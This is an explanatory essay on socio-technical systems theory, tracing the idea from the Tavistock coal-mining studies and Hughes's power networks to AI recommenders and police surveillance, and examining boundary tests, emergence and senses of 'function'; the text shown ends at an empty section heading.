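# Socio-technical systems in AI: how recommender and surveillance systems couple human behaviour to technical function

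## The origin of the idea and its use for AI

A socio-technical system needs both technical parts and human behaviour, usually under shared rules, to work. In a coal mine, for example, cutting machines and conveyors bring up no coal without miners, and the way the miners divide the work affects how much coal the same machines yield. Social scientists in Britain began using the term around 1950 while studying mines. Historians of technology later developed a similar idea for large networks such as electricity supply, and designers of office computer systems took up the British research in the 1970s. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the term to recommenders, the software that chooses what people see on video and shopping sites, and to police surveillance systems.

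### The coal-mining studies

A group of therapists, researchers and consultants founded the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London in 1946. According to *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006), they had developed techniques for helping war-damaged soldiers return to civilian life, and thought these could also improve industrial work, much of which they saw as degrading. Coal was then Britain's chief source of power, and the newly nationalised industry was doing badly. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Institute, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, that miners were still leaving for factory jobs after wages and amenities had improved, and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

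Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the Institute, offered an explanation in a 1951 paper on the "longwall" method of mining. According to *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008), they had interviewed twenty miners at length, along with managers and trainers. Before mechanisation, small groups had mined the coal by hand, each responsible for the whole cycle of work. Nobody outside a group could supervise it continuously underground, so the members led themselves and answered for the result. Trist and Bamforth called this responsible autonomy.

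Mechanised longwall mining replaced those groups with a more factory-like organisation. Machines cut one long face, and a full cycle of work took three shifts. In the pits that the Institute later measured, cuttermen undercut the coal so that explosives could break it from the face. Fillers on the next shift shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof. On the shift after that, pullers moved the conveyor forward while stonemen extended the tunnels, and cutting could begin again. Most men did only one task. The tasks still depended on one another, but the men belonged to different shifts and different pay groups. Supervisors therefore took over coordination, and in Trist's account their control became coercive.

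Trist and Bamforth thought production-line methods suited mines poorly, because conditions at a coal face keep changing, often unpredictably, while a factory manager can keep conditions fairly constant. They attributed the disappointing output to the relation between the new machinery and the work roles that had developed around it, and concluded that the two had to be planned together.

The 1951 paper left out the case that had excited Trist and Bamforth. On a return visit to the South Yorkshire colliery where he had once worked, Bamforth had found miners on a new seam, the Haighmoor, who swapped roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. They had revived practices from the days of hand-working, but with more mechanisation. Trist remembered low absence, few accidents and high output. The regional coal board refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention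 of the seam in print. Thirty years later, Trist wrote that the board was trying to tighten managerial control and feared losing power if groups became more autonomous, though this is only one side's account. The paper therefore had no modern alternative to compare with the longwall, and interviews alone could not show that a different organisation would do better with the same machines.

The Institute made its comparison in the Durham coalfield later in the decade. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one team, shared one pay packet equally, and rotated among tasks and shifts using their own system.

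| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks of running before the first missed cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output, as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The output figures allow for the less efficient haulage on the conventional face. Most of the gap in the first row came from extra work that one group created for another. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and set roof supports without much thought for the pullers. The men who inherited this work were paid extra for it, so nobody objected. Supervisors spent their days bargaining over a price list of 170 items, compared with seven on the composite face.

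One pair of coal faces is limited evidence, and Trist and colleagues claimed to have established only the direction of the effect, not its size. The faces also differed in both pay and how the men were grouped, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. A second comparison, between two composite teams working adjacent faces under the same pay agreement, helps a little. The team that rotated more freely consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work got heavier, its absence rate stayed the same while the other team's rose. Both teams had chosen their own members, though, so some of the difference may be due to who the men were.

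### Joint optimisation

The Tavistock researchers first described their aim as finding the best match between the social and technical sides of a workplace. In the 1960s, Trist's colleague Fred Emery restated this aim as joint optimisation. To turn inputs into outputs, a workplace needs both machinery, which follows the laws of nature, and people, who have their own purposes. Trist calls this relation a "coupling of dissimilars". Emery held that optimising only one side makes the whole workplace perform less well than it could.

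On the conventional coalface in Durham, each trade could do well by its own measure of yards or tons while the cycle as a whole lagged 69% of the time. Walker and colleagues give a reason to expect this more generally. Optimising only the social or the technical side tends to create more interactions that nobody designed, some of them harmful.

Joint optimisation is a recommendation to designers, and it assumes they can choose how to organise work. Engineers of the period mostly designed jobs to fit the machinery. The Durham comparison is evidence that they had a choice, because the same technology worked with at least two ways of organising the work. The Tavistock researchers also held that the people who would use a new system should have a say in its design. Mumford treats democracy at work and more humane work as the movement's two most important values.

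The approach spread unevenly. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results, Trist writes, but it had other priorities. In Ahmedabad, India, weavers at one large mill began working in groups in the 1950s with good results, but other mills did not follow. The leader of the textile union later told Trist that the other owners did not want to share power. Field experiments in Norway in the 1960s drew more interest in Sweden, where between 500 and 1,000 projects to improve work were under way by 1973. Mumford dates the approach's decline to the 1980s and 1990s, when firms turned to lean production and cost cutting. Managers were repeatedly reluctant to give up control, which suggests that better output was never the only consideration in choosing how to organise work.

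### Electric power networks

Most of the Tavistock field studies dealt with single workplaces. Thomas P. Hughes, an American historian of technology, applied similar thinking to whole industries. His book *Networks of Power* (1983) followed the growth of electricity supply between 1880 and 1930, and his 1987 essay *The Evolution of Large Technological Systems* set out the general account. For Hughes, an electric power system includes artefacts such as generators, transformers and transmission lines. It also includes organisations, such as utility companies, equipment manufacturers and the banks that finance both, and the laws that regulate supply. These form one system because they contribute to a common goal and a change in one brings changes in the others. When customers draw more current, the generators have to supply more. When a legislature redraws a utility's territory, the utility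 has reason to build a different network.

The law could matter as much as the equipment. Hughes compared Berlin, Chicago and London, which built very different electricity networks with much the same technology. In London, local authorities guarded their own areas of supply, and many small, separate stations survived long after Chicago had consolidated its own.

Hughes also used the account to explain why large organisations rarely nurture radical inventions. In passages that *A Manifesto For Information System Design* (2004) reproduces from the 1987 essay, Hughes argues that such inventions do nothing for the systems these organisations already run, and may wipe out investments and make the skills of engineers and managers obsolete. The coal board's treatment of the Haighmoor seam fits this pattern fairly well, although the miners' invention was a way of working.

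In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes described the study of technology's interaction with society as an established part of the history of technology. A system that includes banks and legislatures has no obvious boundary, and philosophers at Delft University of Technology have since addressed this problem.

### The 2021 primer and its four claims

The Tavistock approach reached AI through office computing. In the 1970s Mumford helped clerical staff reorganise their work around new systems for sales accounts, stock control and invoicing. In the early 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker that had experience of the approach, began to explore expert systems for its factories and sales offices. Expert systems are an early form of AI that encodes specialists' knowledge. In both cases, the people on the social side of the system were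 employees whose cooperation the firm needed.

A definition for a much wider range of AI systems came from Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*. They wrote this primer at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for the Council of Europe, the body responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council was considering a legal framework for AI, and the primer explained its feasibility study to a general audience. The definition of "socio-technical system" is an entry in the glossary, a few paragraphs long. It contains four claims:

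1. A socio-technical system couples human or social behaviour to the workings of a technical system. Coupling is a two-way dependence: what people do affects what the technical part does, and the technical part affects what people do.
2. The coupling gives rise to new functions that are not reducible to either the human or the technical elements. Leslie and colleagues call these functions emergent, which means that they belong to the whole because of how its parts interact.
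3. The technical part restructures human behaviour. It does so by intervening in what people do, in their attitudes, or in their relations to the world.
4. A system may also count as socio-technical because its existence, its implementation or its effects implicate political, economic or social relations among people.

Claims 1 to 3 stay close to the Tavistock tradition. Claim 4 is broader than some of that tradition allowed. In 1959 Emery proposed reserving the term "socio-technical" for organisations whose output depends directly on their material equipment. He wanted to exclude those concerned mainly with upholding norms or settling the position of interest groups, even if they used some technology. Trist was less strict and thought mass media could count. Leslie and colleagues accept political and economic relations as a ground in their own right, which brings them closer to Hughes, who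 counted laws and banks as parts of the electric power system.

The glossary entry omits the design programme, however. Joint optimisation gave managers and engineers a goal, while the entry describes a kind of system and offers no advice on building one. It does refer to the goals that a technology "is meant to, or does, achieve". That wording allows for a difference between a system's intended and actual functions, like the one the Durham researchers found when a layout meant for steady production kept the men on other work for a third of their time.

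### Recommenders and police surveillance

Leslie and colleagues illustrate the definition with recommenders, which are common on retail, video and social media sites. A recommender is software that selects and orders items for each person, using records of past behaviour. On the video site in their example, the software analyses the viewing of thousands or millions of people and bases its recommendations to each viewer on people with similar records. If two people have watched the same ten cooking videos and one goes on to watch an eleventh, the software may suggest it to the other. Leslie and colleagues call this socio-technical because the software depends on knowledge about its viewers and because the purpose of the analysis is to produce a certain behaviour in them. The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs a system and sets its goals, wants people to keep watching because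 their viewing generates advertising revenue. On a shopping site, the operator wants people to buy. Unlike the Durham miners, viewers and shoppers do not work for the operator, and they may not know how much their own behaviour contributes to what the site shows to others.

Their other example is police surveillance, the collection and analysis of information about people and places by law enforcement agencies. One form is predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where police go or whom they watch. Another is face recognition, in which an investigator submits a picture of an unknown person and the software compares it with stored photographs. The software returns a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces, and the investigator judges whether any is the right one. Live versions check the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. The glossary entry discusses police surveillance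 under claim 4, without singling out either technology. Leslie and colleagues argue that the adoption and use of these systems have political dimensions, because past choices by governments and police have made surveillance fall more heavily on some people than on others. Two cities could buy identical cameras and software and still end up with different relations between residents and police, depending on which streets officials chose to cover and whose faces they put on the watchlist.

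## Which people and rules belong to the system

The officials who choose where police cameras go, the people on a watchlist and the laws on surveillance all affect what a face recognition system does, but it is less clear which of them are parts of the system and which belong to its surroundings. Engineers have the same difficulty with airports and power grids. A division at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies large engineering systems treated society as one of three defining dimensions of every such system, but also as the system's context. It allowed economic, legal and political factors to count as internal for some purposes and external for others. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, asked which purposes these were and whose, then proposed their own test for what belongs to the system.

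### The Delft test

Kroes and his co-authors, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, hold that a system's intended function makes its parts one system. Something belongs to the system if the system needs it to perform that function and people can design it. An aeroplane needs air, but nobody designs the air, so it is part of the surroundings. An airline can design its in-flight films, but the plane can reach its destination without them, so they are not part of the system either.

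Kroes and colleagues apply the test at three scales. The tyre on an aeroplane's landing gear works without anyone's help. The aeroplane as a whole needs a pilot, so the pilot is part of it, and engineers have to allow for pilots' abilities and limits. Training can redesign a pilot's behaviour, though nobody designs a pilot the way they design a wing. Civil aviation also needs air-traffic controllers, check-in staff and mechanics, and it could not run as it does without licences, insurance and laws. Kroes and colleagues reserve the term "socio-technical" for systems like civil aviation, which cannot perform their function without both people and institutions, meaning social rules rather than organisations.

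Kroes and colleagues argue against counting only the hardware, as an engineer might prefer, because the hardware of civil aviation may not be a system at all. It is hard to find any technical relation between a runway, a luggage belt and a booking system. They belong together because people use them to get passengers from one place to another.

Which people and rules belong to a system depends on its function. An aeroplane and civil aviation are in different classes, even though pilots need a licence in both cases. A competent pilot can get an aeroplane into the air without a licence, but a public transport service relies on licensing to keep incompetent pilots out. Similarly, face recognition software can compare two photographs with no staff and no rules, but finding a suspect also takes an investigator and rules about what the police may do with a match. By the Delft test, the comparison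 software is a technical artefact and the police system that uses it is socio-technical.

### Four roles for people

Kroes and colleagues distinguish four roles people can have. Some perform a sub-function inside the system, as pilots do. Users pursue their own goals with it, as passengers do. Designers work out what the system should be, or set the norms that other designers must follow. Finally, people who perform a sub-function may redesign the system from within, for example if air-traffic controllers work out a new way of handing flights over to one another. Kroes and colleagues see redesign from within as a decisive break with traditional engineering, in which designers stand outside what they design.

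One way to tell a part of the system from a user is to ask whether a machine could take the person's place. An autopilot can replace a pilot, but replacing the passengers with "auto-passengers" would be absurd because the flight would have no purpose. One person can be both a part and a user. Someone who drives herself to work is part of the transport system as its driver, but not as its user.

A viewer of a recommended feed resembles this driver. She uses the feed to find something to watch, and her viewing also supplies the software with records, a sub-function for which the operator does not pay her. The operator can also redesign her behaviour, for instance by making the next video start automatically. She can hardly watch without supplying data, because the same act does both. Unlike the driver, who knows when she is driving, she may never notice that she performs a function in the system.

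Other people could do part of the viewer's work, since the operator could get some of the same information from questionnaires or paid reviewers. But a machine could not replace her as an audience, because a program that played videos to an empty room would be no use to the people who made the videos or to the advertisers. The viewer also has some power to redesign the system from within. If she skips videos that she would enjoy but thinks are bad for her, the software may offer her fewer of them.

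Advertisers use the same site for a different purpose, to reach likely buyers. They also perform a sub-function by paying for the service, much as banks do in civil aviation. Advertisers are necessary only under the current design, because a site that charged its viewers could do without them.

A police officer can have all four roles. Officers perform a sub-function when they patrol where the software directs and record the crimes they find there, or when they investigate a case and pick a face from a candidate list. Software could make that choice instead by always accepting the top-ranked face, though this might be a terrible idea. Officers are also users, because they want to solve cases. They redesign the system from within if they ignore predictions they consider useless, and senior officers act as designers when they specify what the software should look for.

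The person under surveillance fits none of these roles easily. She pursues no goal with the system, did not design it and has no job in it. Like an airline passenger, she could not sensibly be replaced by a machine, but the passenger chose to fly. The boundary test might still count her as part of the system, because police cannot find suspects without people to watch, and part of the aim of surveillance may be to change how people behave. She would then belong to the system without having a recognised role in it. Kroes and colleagues took their examples from driving and flying, where most of the people they discuss have bought a ticket or taken a job. An example that included people living under a flight path would have raised the same problem.

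Some accounts include the people whom a system watches or assesses. Kroes and colleagues report that Hughes, the historian of electric power, excluded from a system only things that have a one-way relation with it. Watched people affect police records, and the records affect who is watched, so by this criterion the watched people are part of the system. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) discusses software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and counts inmates, judges, prison staff and attorneys among the people involved. Leslie and colleagues use the word "subject" for someone about whom an AI system makes or supports a decision. They hold that a subject may need to know how the decision was made, and needs a way to challenge it before a person with authority to change it.

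"Subject", the person being watched, is a useful fifth role. If she is part of the system, designers have to provide a complaints procedure just as they have to provide a camera, but they can treat her complaints as interference if she is only part of the surroundings.

### Rules, and what AI adds to them

Rules can matter as much as software, since two government agencies could run the same algorithm and treat people very differently. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, give the example of an agency that uses an algorithm to find possible welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed several conflicting measures of fairness for such algorithms, so the agency first has to decide which unfairness matters most and who needs protection from it. Even with a well-chosen measure, the system's fairness also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the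 algorithm's advice, whether the agency puts more weight on catching fraud or on avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can submit further evidence or appeal to an independent body.

Kudina and van de Poel count both formal rules, such as a right of appeal, and habits, such as an unspoken expectation that staff will follow the software, as institutions. People can design institutions to some extent, but most grow out of earlier interactions between people.

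Kroes and colleagues count a rule as part of the system insofar as people introduced it specifically to keep the system functioning. A requirement to train the officers who judge candidate lists would qualify. A privacy law that restricts police cameras is harder to place, because legislators did not pass it to help the police find suspects. Whether it belongs to the system depends on how the intended function is described. The law is part of the surroundings if the function is only to find suspects, but part of the system if the function is to find suspects while respecting residents' rights.

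The Delft analysis predates current forms of AI and recognises three kinds of element: people, technical artefacts and institutions. Van de Poel, who co-wrote it, proposed in 2020 that AI systems have two more, artificial agents and technical rules. Kudina and van de Poel describe artificial agents as non-human agents that have no intentions but adapt to what happens around them. Technical rules regulate how artificial agents interact with one another and with other technology, much as institutions regulate people. On a video site, the ranking software would be an artificial agent if it adjusts its rankings in response to each day's clicks. A line of code that limits how many advertisements another program may insert into the ranking would be a technical rule.

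The reason for the addition is that older socio-technical systems learned and adapted only through people. In a mine, for example, people rearranged the shifts. A recommender can change its behaviour after a week of new data without anyone in the company deciding on the change or even knowing about it. This is a source of redesign from within that Kroes and colleagues did not consider. They did foresee machines taking over sub-functions, and in their table they put a question mark in place of an example of a system that needs institutions but no people to run it. Software that did all the work under human laws would be such an example. It still could not replace the users, since an agent without intentions has no purposes of its own to pursue.

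It is debatable whether artificial agents need a separate category. Such a category suits recommenders, which keep learning from their viewers. It suits face recognition less well, because a program that compares photographs may not change until its supplier updates it, which makes it hard to distinguish from an ordinary artefact. How much a program adapts in use seems more informative than whether it counts as AI.

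### The objection that every technology is socio-technical

Many writers now apply the term "socio-technical" to every system. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), which describes a tool for complying with European law, states that "All systems are inherently sociotechnical". *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher*, by a senior researcher at the Data & Society institute, starts from the assumption that no system is purely technical. *You Can't Get There From Here* (2025) defines a socio-technical system as the interaction between people and technology. If they are right, calling a recommender socio-technical does not distinguish it from any other technology that people use.

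These writers have a point, and Kroes and colleagues accept part of it. They argue that an object has a technical function only because people have purposes for it. A television set goes on playing after everyone has left the room, but without people who wanted to watch something it would be only a physical object. Every technology depends on people in that sense, but not every technology needs people as working parts or rules to coordinate them. A television, for example, plays without anyone performing a task inside it. The Delft test is based on this difference, so it is compatible with all technology being human in origin and purpose, yet still excludes the television, the tyre and the aeroplane.

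The test also distinguishes between uses of similar AI. A camera that detects faces to focus on them needs a photographer to point it, as the aeroplane needs a pilot, but it can take a sharp picture without any institution. A police watchlist depends on institutions, because somebody has to decide who goes on it and what officers do after an alert.

The fourth claim in the primer by Leslie and colleagues, about political, economic and social relations, rules out much less. The landing-gear tyre appears to qualify, because workers make it and an airline buys it, so its existence implicates economic relations. A stricter reader could take "implicate" to mean that a system must change people's relations with one another. But the glossary gives no such threshold, and its example of police surveillance would qualify under either reading.

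The broad claim does cover past choices about whom the police should watch, which the Delft test leaves out. Nobody can redesign a past choice, so by the Delft test these choices lie outside the system, even though the crime records that resulted from them lie inside. A researcher who only wanted a list of parts could leave that history out, but anyone asking whether the system treats people justly would have to include it. The Delft test is the better guide to what a system consists of, and the broad claim is more useful as a reminder of what to ask about it.

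A definition can also fail because its boundary is too wide. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) counts even the external environment among the things a socio-technical system integrates, which leaves nothing outside the system. In practice, the paper still seems to have needed a boundary for its case study of software that warns of hydrogen leaks while ships take on fuel. The parts it names there are the control-room staff, the software with its sensors, and the procedures and organisation behind them.

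Several researchers complain that the term "socio-technical" has lost much of its meaning. For *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) searched three academic databases and found 1,525 articles to screen. Their preliminary review describes some authors who use the term to make a technical product look legitimate or legally compliant, perhaps by adding a checklist of social concerns at the end. Other authors try to change how developers build AI, or use the idea to criticise who benefits from it. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the terminology has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". This is an informed impression, because they were still screening articles and did not report how many fell into each group. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, Johnson (2026) also finds the term diluted from its origins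 in coal-mining research. Emery was already trying to restrict its use in 1959.

### Systems without an agreed function

The Delft test avoids being trivial by relying on a system's intended function, but Kroes and colleagues doubt that large systems always have one. A tyre's function is clear, but they ask what the function of an airport is, and whether it makes sense to speak of using one properly. Many parties have a stake in an airport, each may have its own view of what it is for, and generally none can impose that view on the rest.

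Which people and rules belong to a video site's system depends on the site's function. If its function is to earn advertising revenue, the advertisers, the sales staff and the rules for selling space all belong. If its function is to help people find videos they value, the advertisers are there only because the company chose to fund the site that way, and a subscription or a public grant could pay for it instead. Similarly, if police surveillance is meant to keep residents safe rather than to identify suspects, the system also includes residents who are willing to report crimes.

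The test therefore gives a different boundary for each function, and the parties can still disagree about the function. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single correct list of parts, but less so for someone who states the function first and accepts that others may start from a different one. The word "intended" is also a problem, because systems do things that nobody intended, and theories of function differ on whether those count as functions.

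Kroes and colleagues doubt that anyone can set a system's function for everyone involved. If nobody can, they conclude, then nobody can design and control the whole system from one central point, and the people inside it will keep changing it. Kudina and van de Poel add that some socio-technical systems may be too complex to design in the strict sense, although people can often still design ways to intervene in them.

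Where people draw a system's boundary partly determines which interventions they consider. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes this argument about the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote to prepare for a summit in Paris. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters to make an application that people can interact with. It does not list the users as components. Dobbe regards this as a definition of the technical subsystem only. Such a definition directs attention to repairs of the model, filter or interface, and away from work protocols, training requirements and bans.

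The criticism of the glossary is fair, but it applies less to the report as a whole, which also recommends attention to organisations and human factors, as Dobbe acknowledges. A narrow definition is also useful because it lets developers test a model and its filters before they know who will use them. But such tests cannot establish that the system will be safe in use. The report itself concludes that they often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

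Dobbe gives two examples in which a system's safety does not depend only on how reliable its components are. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because crews receive new measurements and have trained for sudden changes. Face recognition has become more accurate, which could help malicious people marginalise a group more reliably. A better model would not help that group, though a ban or a limit on who may run searches might.

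## Functions that neither the people nor the machine has alone

The harm that a ban on face searches prevents requires both a program and someone to use it. Leslie and colleagues go further when they call the new functions of a socio-technical system emergent and irreducible to either its people or its technology. They do not argue for this, but the reasoning is probably something like the following, where F is anything the system does:

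1. The people and the software together do F.
2. The software does not do F without the people.
3. The people do not do F without the software.
4. So F belongs to the whole system and to neither part alone.

Whether the premises are true depends on how one describes F. People watched television for hours before recommenders existed, so premise 3 is false if F is keeping an audience watching. The premise is more plausible if F is narrower, such as finding each of a million viewers a video that people with similar records have watched.

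Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is modest. Suppose someone puts two 60-kilogram sacks on a shelf that can hold 100 kilograms. The shelf breaks, though neither sack would have broken it alone. The sacks don't affect each other, and their weights just add up. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) similarly complains in *Varieties of Emergence* that if a property is emergent whenever no part has it, then filing cabinets and packs of cards have plenty of emergent properties.

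According to Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, most scientists use a stricter definition, in which a property is emergent if it depends on how the parts fit together. The shelf's breaking doesn't meet this definition, because it happens whichever sack is on the left. In the Durham mines, by contrast, the way the men divided the work seems to have affected output. The four-step argument leaves out how the parts fit together, so showing emergence in this sense requires further evidence about how the people and the software interact.

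### Weak and strong emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the milder of two kinds of emergence that philosophers discuss. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the parts, the rules they follow and any outside influences, but only by simulating the interactions step by step, because no formula gives the answer sooner.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows so irregularly that the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run the game. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, contrasts this with a game in which every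 cell comes alive at the next step, whatever its neighbours' states. Both games consist only of cells following a local rule, but predicting the outcome of the second doesn't require a simulation.

A large recommender is a bit like the Game of Life, because each click can change what the software shows to other viewers, whose clicks then change what it shows next. The exact course of events can probably be derived only by simulating each step. This is a conjecture, because Bedau's definition assumes explicit rules for every part and nobody has such rules for viewers. An operator might still forecast next month's total viewing quite accurately from past months, but that would not refute the conjecture, because the definition concerns only derivations from the parts, not generalisations from experience.

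*Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to the philosopher Jessica Wilson the objection that weak emergence is only about what people can know. Bedau had already replied that even a perfect calculator would have to go through all the steps, only faster. He also describes a transit strike that fills the roads with cars. Each driver is late because of the particular cars in front, but other cars would have delayed them too. The density of traffic therefore explains something that the histories of individual cars leave out. Bedau concedes that the objection is sound for some other cases of weak emergence, which have no such pattern.

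Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. In his view, an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including the facts of economics. Such a reasoner could presumably deduce viewing figures and police patrols too. If viewers' experiences are strongly emergent, this is because viewers have minds, and the same would be true of someone reading a newspaper.

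Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little use for it in science. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that both weak and strong emergence are possible in principle, but agrees that only weak emergence is compatible with a purely physical world.

*Emergent Properties*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the British philosopher C. D. Broad's criterion for something stronger than weak emergence. It requires that even complete knowledge of the parts, in isolation and in other combinations, would not be enough to deduce how the whole behaves. A developer's knowledge of viewers is far from complete, so the failure of laboratory tests to predict how a feed would behave is only weak evidence of this stronger emergence.

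By the glossary's definition, a function cannot be reduced to the people alone or to the technology alone, but it may still be reducible to both together with their interactions. The claim therefore does not require strong emergence. Read this way, it is plausible and still useful, since it implies that an engineer who inspects only the software may miss what the system does.

### Three senses of "function"

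"Function" is as ambiguous as "emergent". It often means what a designer or operator intends, and Kroes and colleagues use this sense to draw a system's boundary. A thing can have an intended function that it cannot perform. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, accepts that someone might properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it cannot prevent any.

Cummins was more interested in how a system does what it does. To explain how an assembly line can make a product, we describe what the workers and machines at each point can do and how the line combines their tasks. A worker can do many things, but her function on the line is whichever of them this explanation relies on. More exactly, a part has the function of doing *x* in a system, relative to an explanation of how the system can do *y*, if the part can do *x* there and the explanation is correct and relies on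 that capacity.

This kind of function does not require a designer. Cummins imagines that a stone fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Which of a thing's effects count as its function depends on what one is trying to explain. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helps explain how blood carries food and oxygen around the body.

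Cummins assigns functions to the parts of a system, and to a whole only as part of something larger. Keeping people watching is therefore a capacity of a video site, and it becomes a function when the site is considered as part of a company that sells advertising. Cummins adds that this kind of explanation is most worthwhile when the parts do simpler and different things from the whole. A recommender fits this description well, because each user just clicks on videos, while the whole system predicts what a stranger will enjoy.

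The third sense comes from sociology. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) distinguishes two kinds of consequence that help a specified person, group or society to adapt: manifest functions, which people intend, and latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. One of his examples of a latent function comes from the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremonies do not produce rain, but they bring scattered members of the group together and may strengthen its identity.

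Merton's definition of "latent function" covers only beneficial effects and requires the analyst to say who benefits, though some writers use the term for any regular side effect. Under his definition, an effect that is recognised but not intended is neither latent nor manifest. If researchers show an operator that its site has an unintended effect, the effect is no longer latent, but it becomes manifest only if the operator starts to intend it.

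### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

The British management theorist Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does. In a 2001 speech, he recommended this maxim as a better starting point than the usual assumptions about good intentions. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, interprets it strongly, advising people to begin by assuming that an institution's outputs are exactly what its designers wanted. The maxim appeals to anyone studying a recommender or a police force from outside, because actions are usually easier to observe than motives.

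The problem with the maxim is that systems do many things, not all of them intended. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that by this maxim, New York's buses exist to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, and a cancer hospital exists to cure only two-thirds of its patients. The emissions are a side effect, and the hospital falls short because cancer is hard to cure. Many readers defended a milder version, which Alexander describes in a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the maxim's initials). They argued that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering, but objects that Beer worded the maxim as if it were the only possible explanation.

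One way to separate a system's purposes from its side effects is to ask what the people in charge would do if an effect disappeared. New York's transit managers would not try to restore their buses' carbon dioxide emissions if these stopped, but a video company would probably undo a software update that cut viewing time by a third. McClamrock, in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, gives this approach some support by arguing, against Cummins, that a thing's function can help explain why it is there. If a company tries autoplay and keeps it because viewing rises, then longer viewing is part of why the feature still exists, whatever its inventor intended.

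Longer viewing is a function of a video site in two of the three senses. Leslie and colleagues say operators intend it, and it helps explain how the company can sell advertising. It is not a latent function, because the company knows about it and wants it.

Political attitude change is less straightforward. An advertiser who promotes a candidate intends to change attitudes, while the operator may only want the fee. A feed might also make some viewers more hostile to a political party without anyone planning it. In Cummins's sense, this hostility would be a function only if it helped explain something the site can do, for instance if hostile viewers came back more often. In Merton's sense, it could be a latent function for a rival party that gained votes without knowing why. Otherwise it is a side effect, though it may matter more than any of the site's functions.

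Repeated patrols of the same streets can also have different functions for different people. A police chief who buys prediction software intends officers to go where crime is likely, but may not have intended them to keep returning to the same few blocks. If those patrols produce many of the department's arrests, they help it report a high total. If that total also protects the department's budget and nobody has noticed the connection, the patrols have a latent function for the department. Residents whom officers stop repeatedly may get no benefit from the patrols.

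### Four imagined cases

Coupling between people and software can exist without weak emergence, and it needs only one person. Suppose a recommender has a single user. The software cannot compare her with similar viewers, so it loses the ability that Leslie and colleagues use as their example. But it can still learn from her clicks, and she can only click on what it shows her, so the two are coupled. If the software always shows more of whatever she clicked on last, and she always clicks on the first item, then one cooking video leads to cooking videos forever, which anyone can predict without a simulation.

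In another case, engineers train a model on records of human behaviour and then freeze it, so that it learns nothing more. The system may still be coupled, depending on what they freeze. If the model takes each viewer's recent clicks as input, her behaviour still affects what it shows her, even though its settings never change. If it gives everyone the same fixed list, influence runs only from the software to the people. The list reflects past behaviour, like a printed guide to last year's best-selling books, but what people do now doesn't change it. If the engineers retrain the model every year, the coupling returns, but more slowly.

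A street camera whose footage nobody watches is a harder case. Cummins notes that something can be capable of pumping without functioning as a pump, and in the same way this camera could help to identify suspects but does not. It may still deter people who see it, as an empty casing might. In that case people affect what the camera records and the camera affects what people do, which seems to satisfy the definition of coupling, but the recording does not contribute to the deterrence. The definition works better if it also requires both directions of influence to contribute to the same function.

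An officer who runs a face search and ignores the candidate list has affected what the software does, but the software has not affected her investigation, so on this occasion the two have not identified anyone together. One ignored search is weak evidence about a police force whose officers usually follow up their results. If officers always ignored the lists and the force kept paying for them, a researcher following Merton's account of the rain ceremonies would look for another benefit, such as making investigations appear thorough.

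### A substitution test

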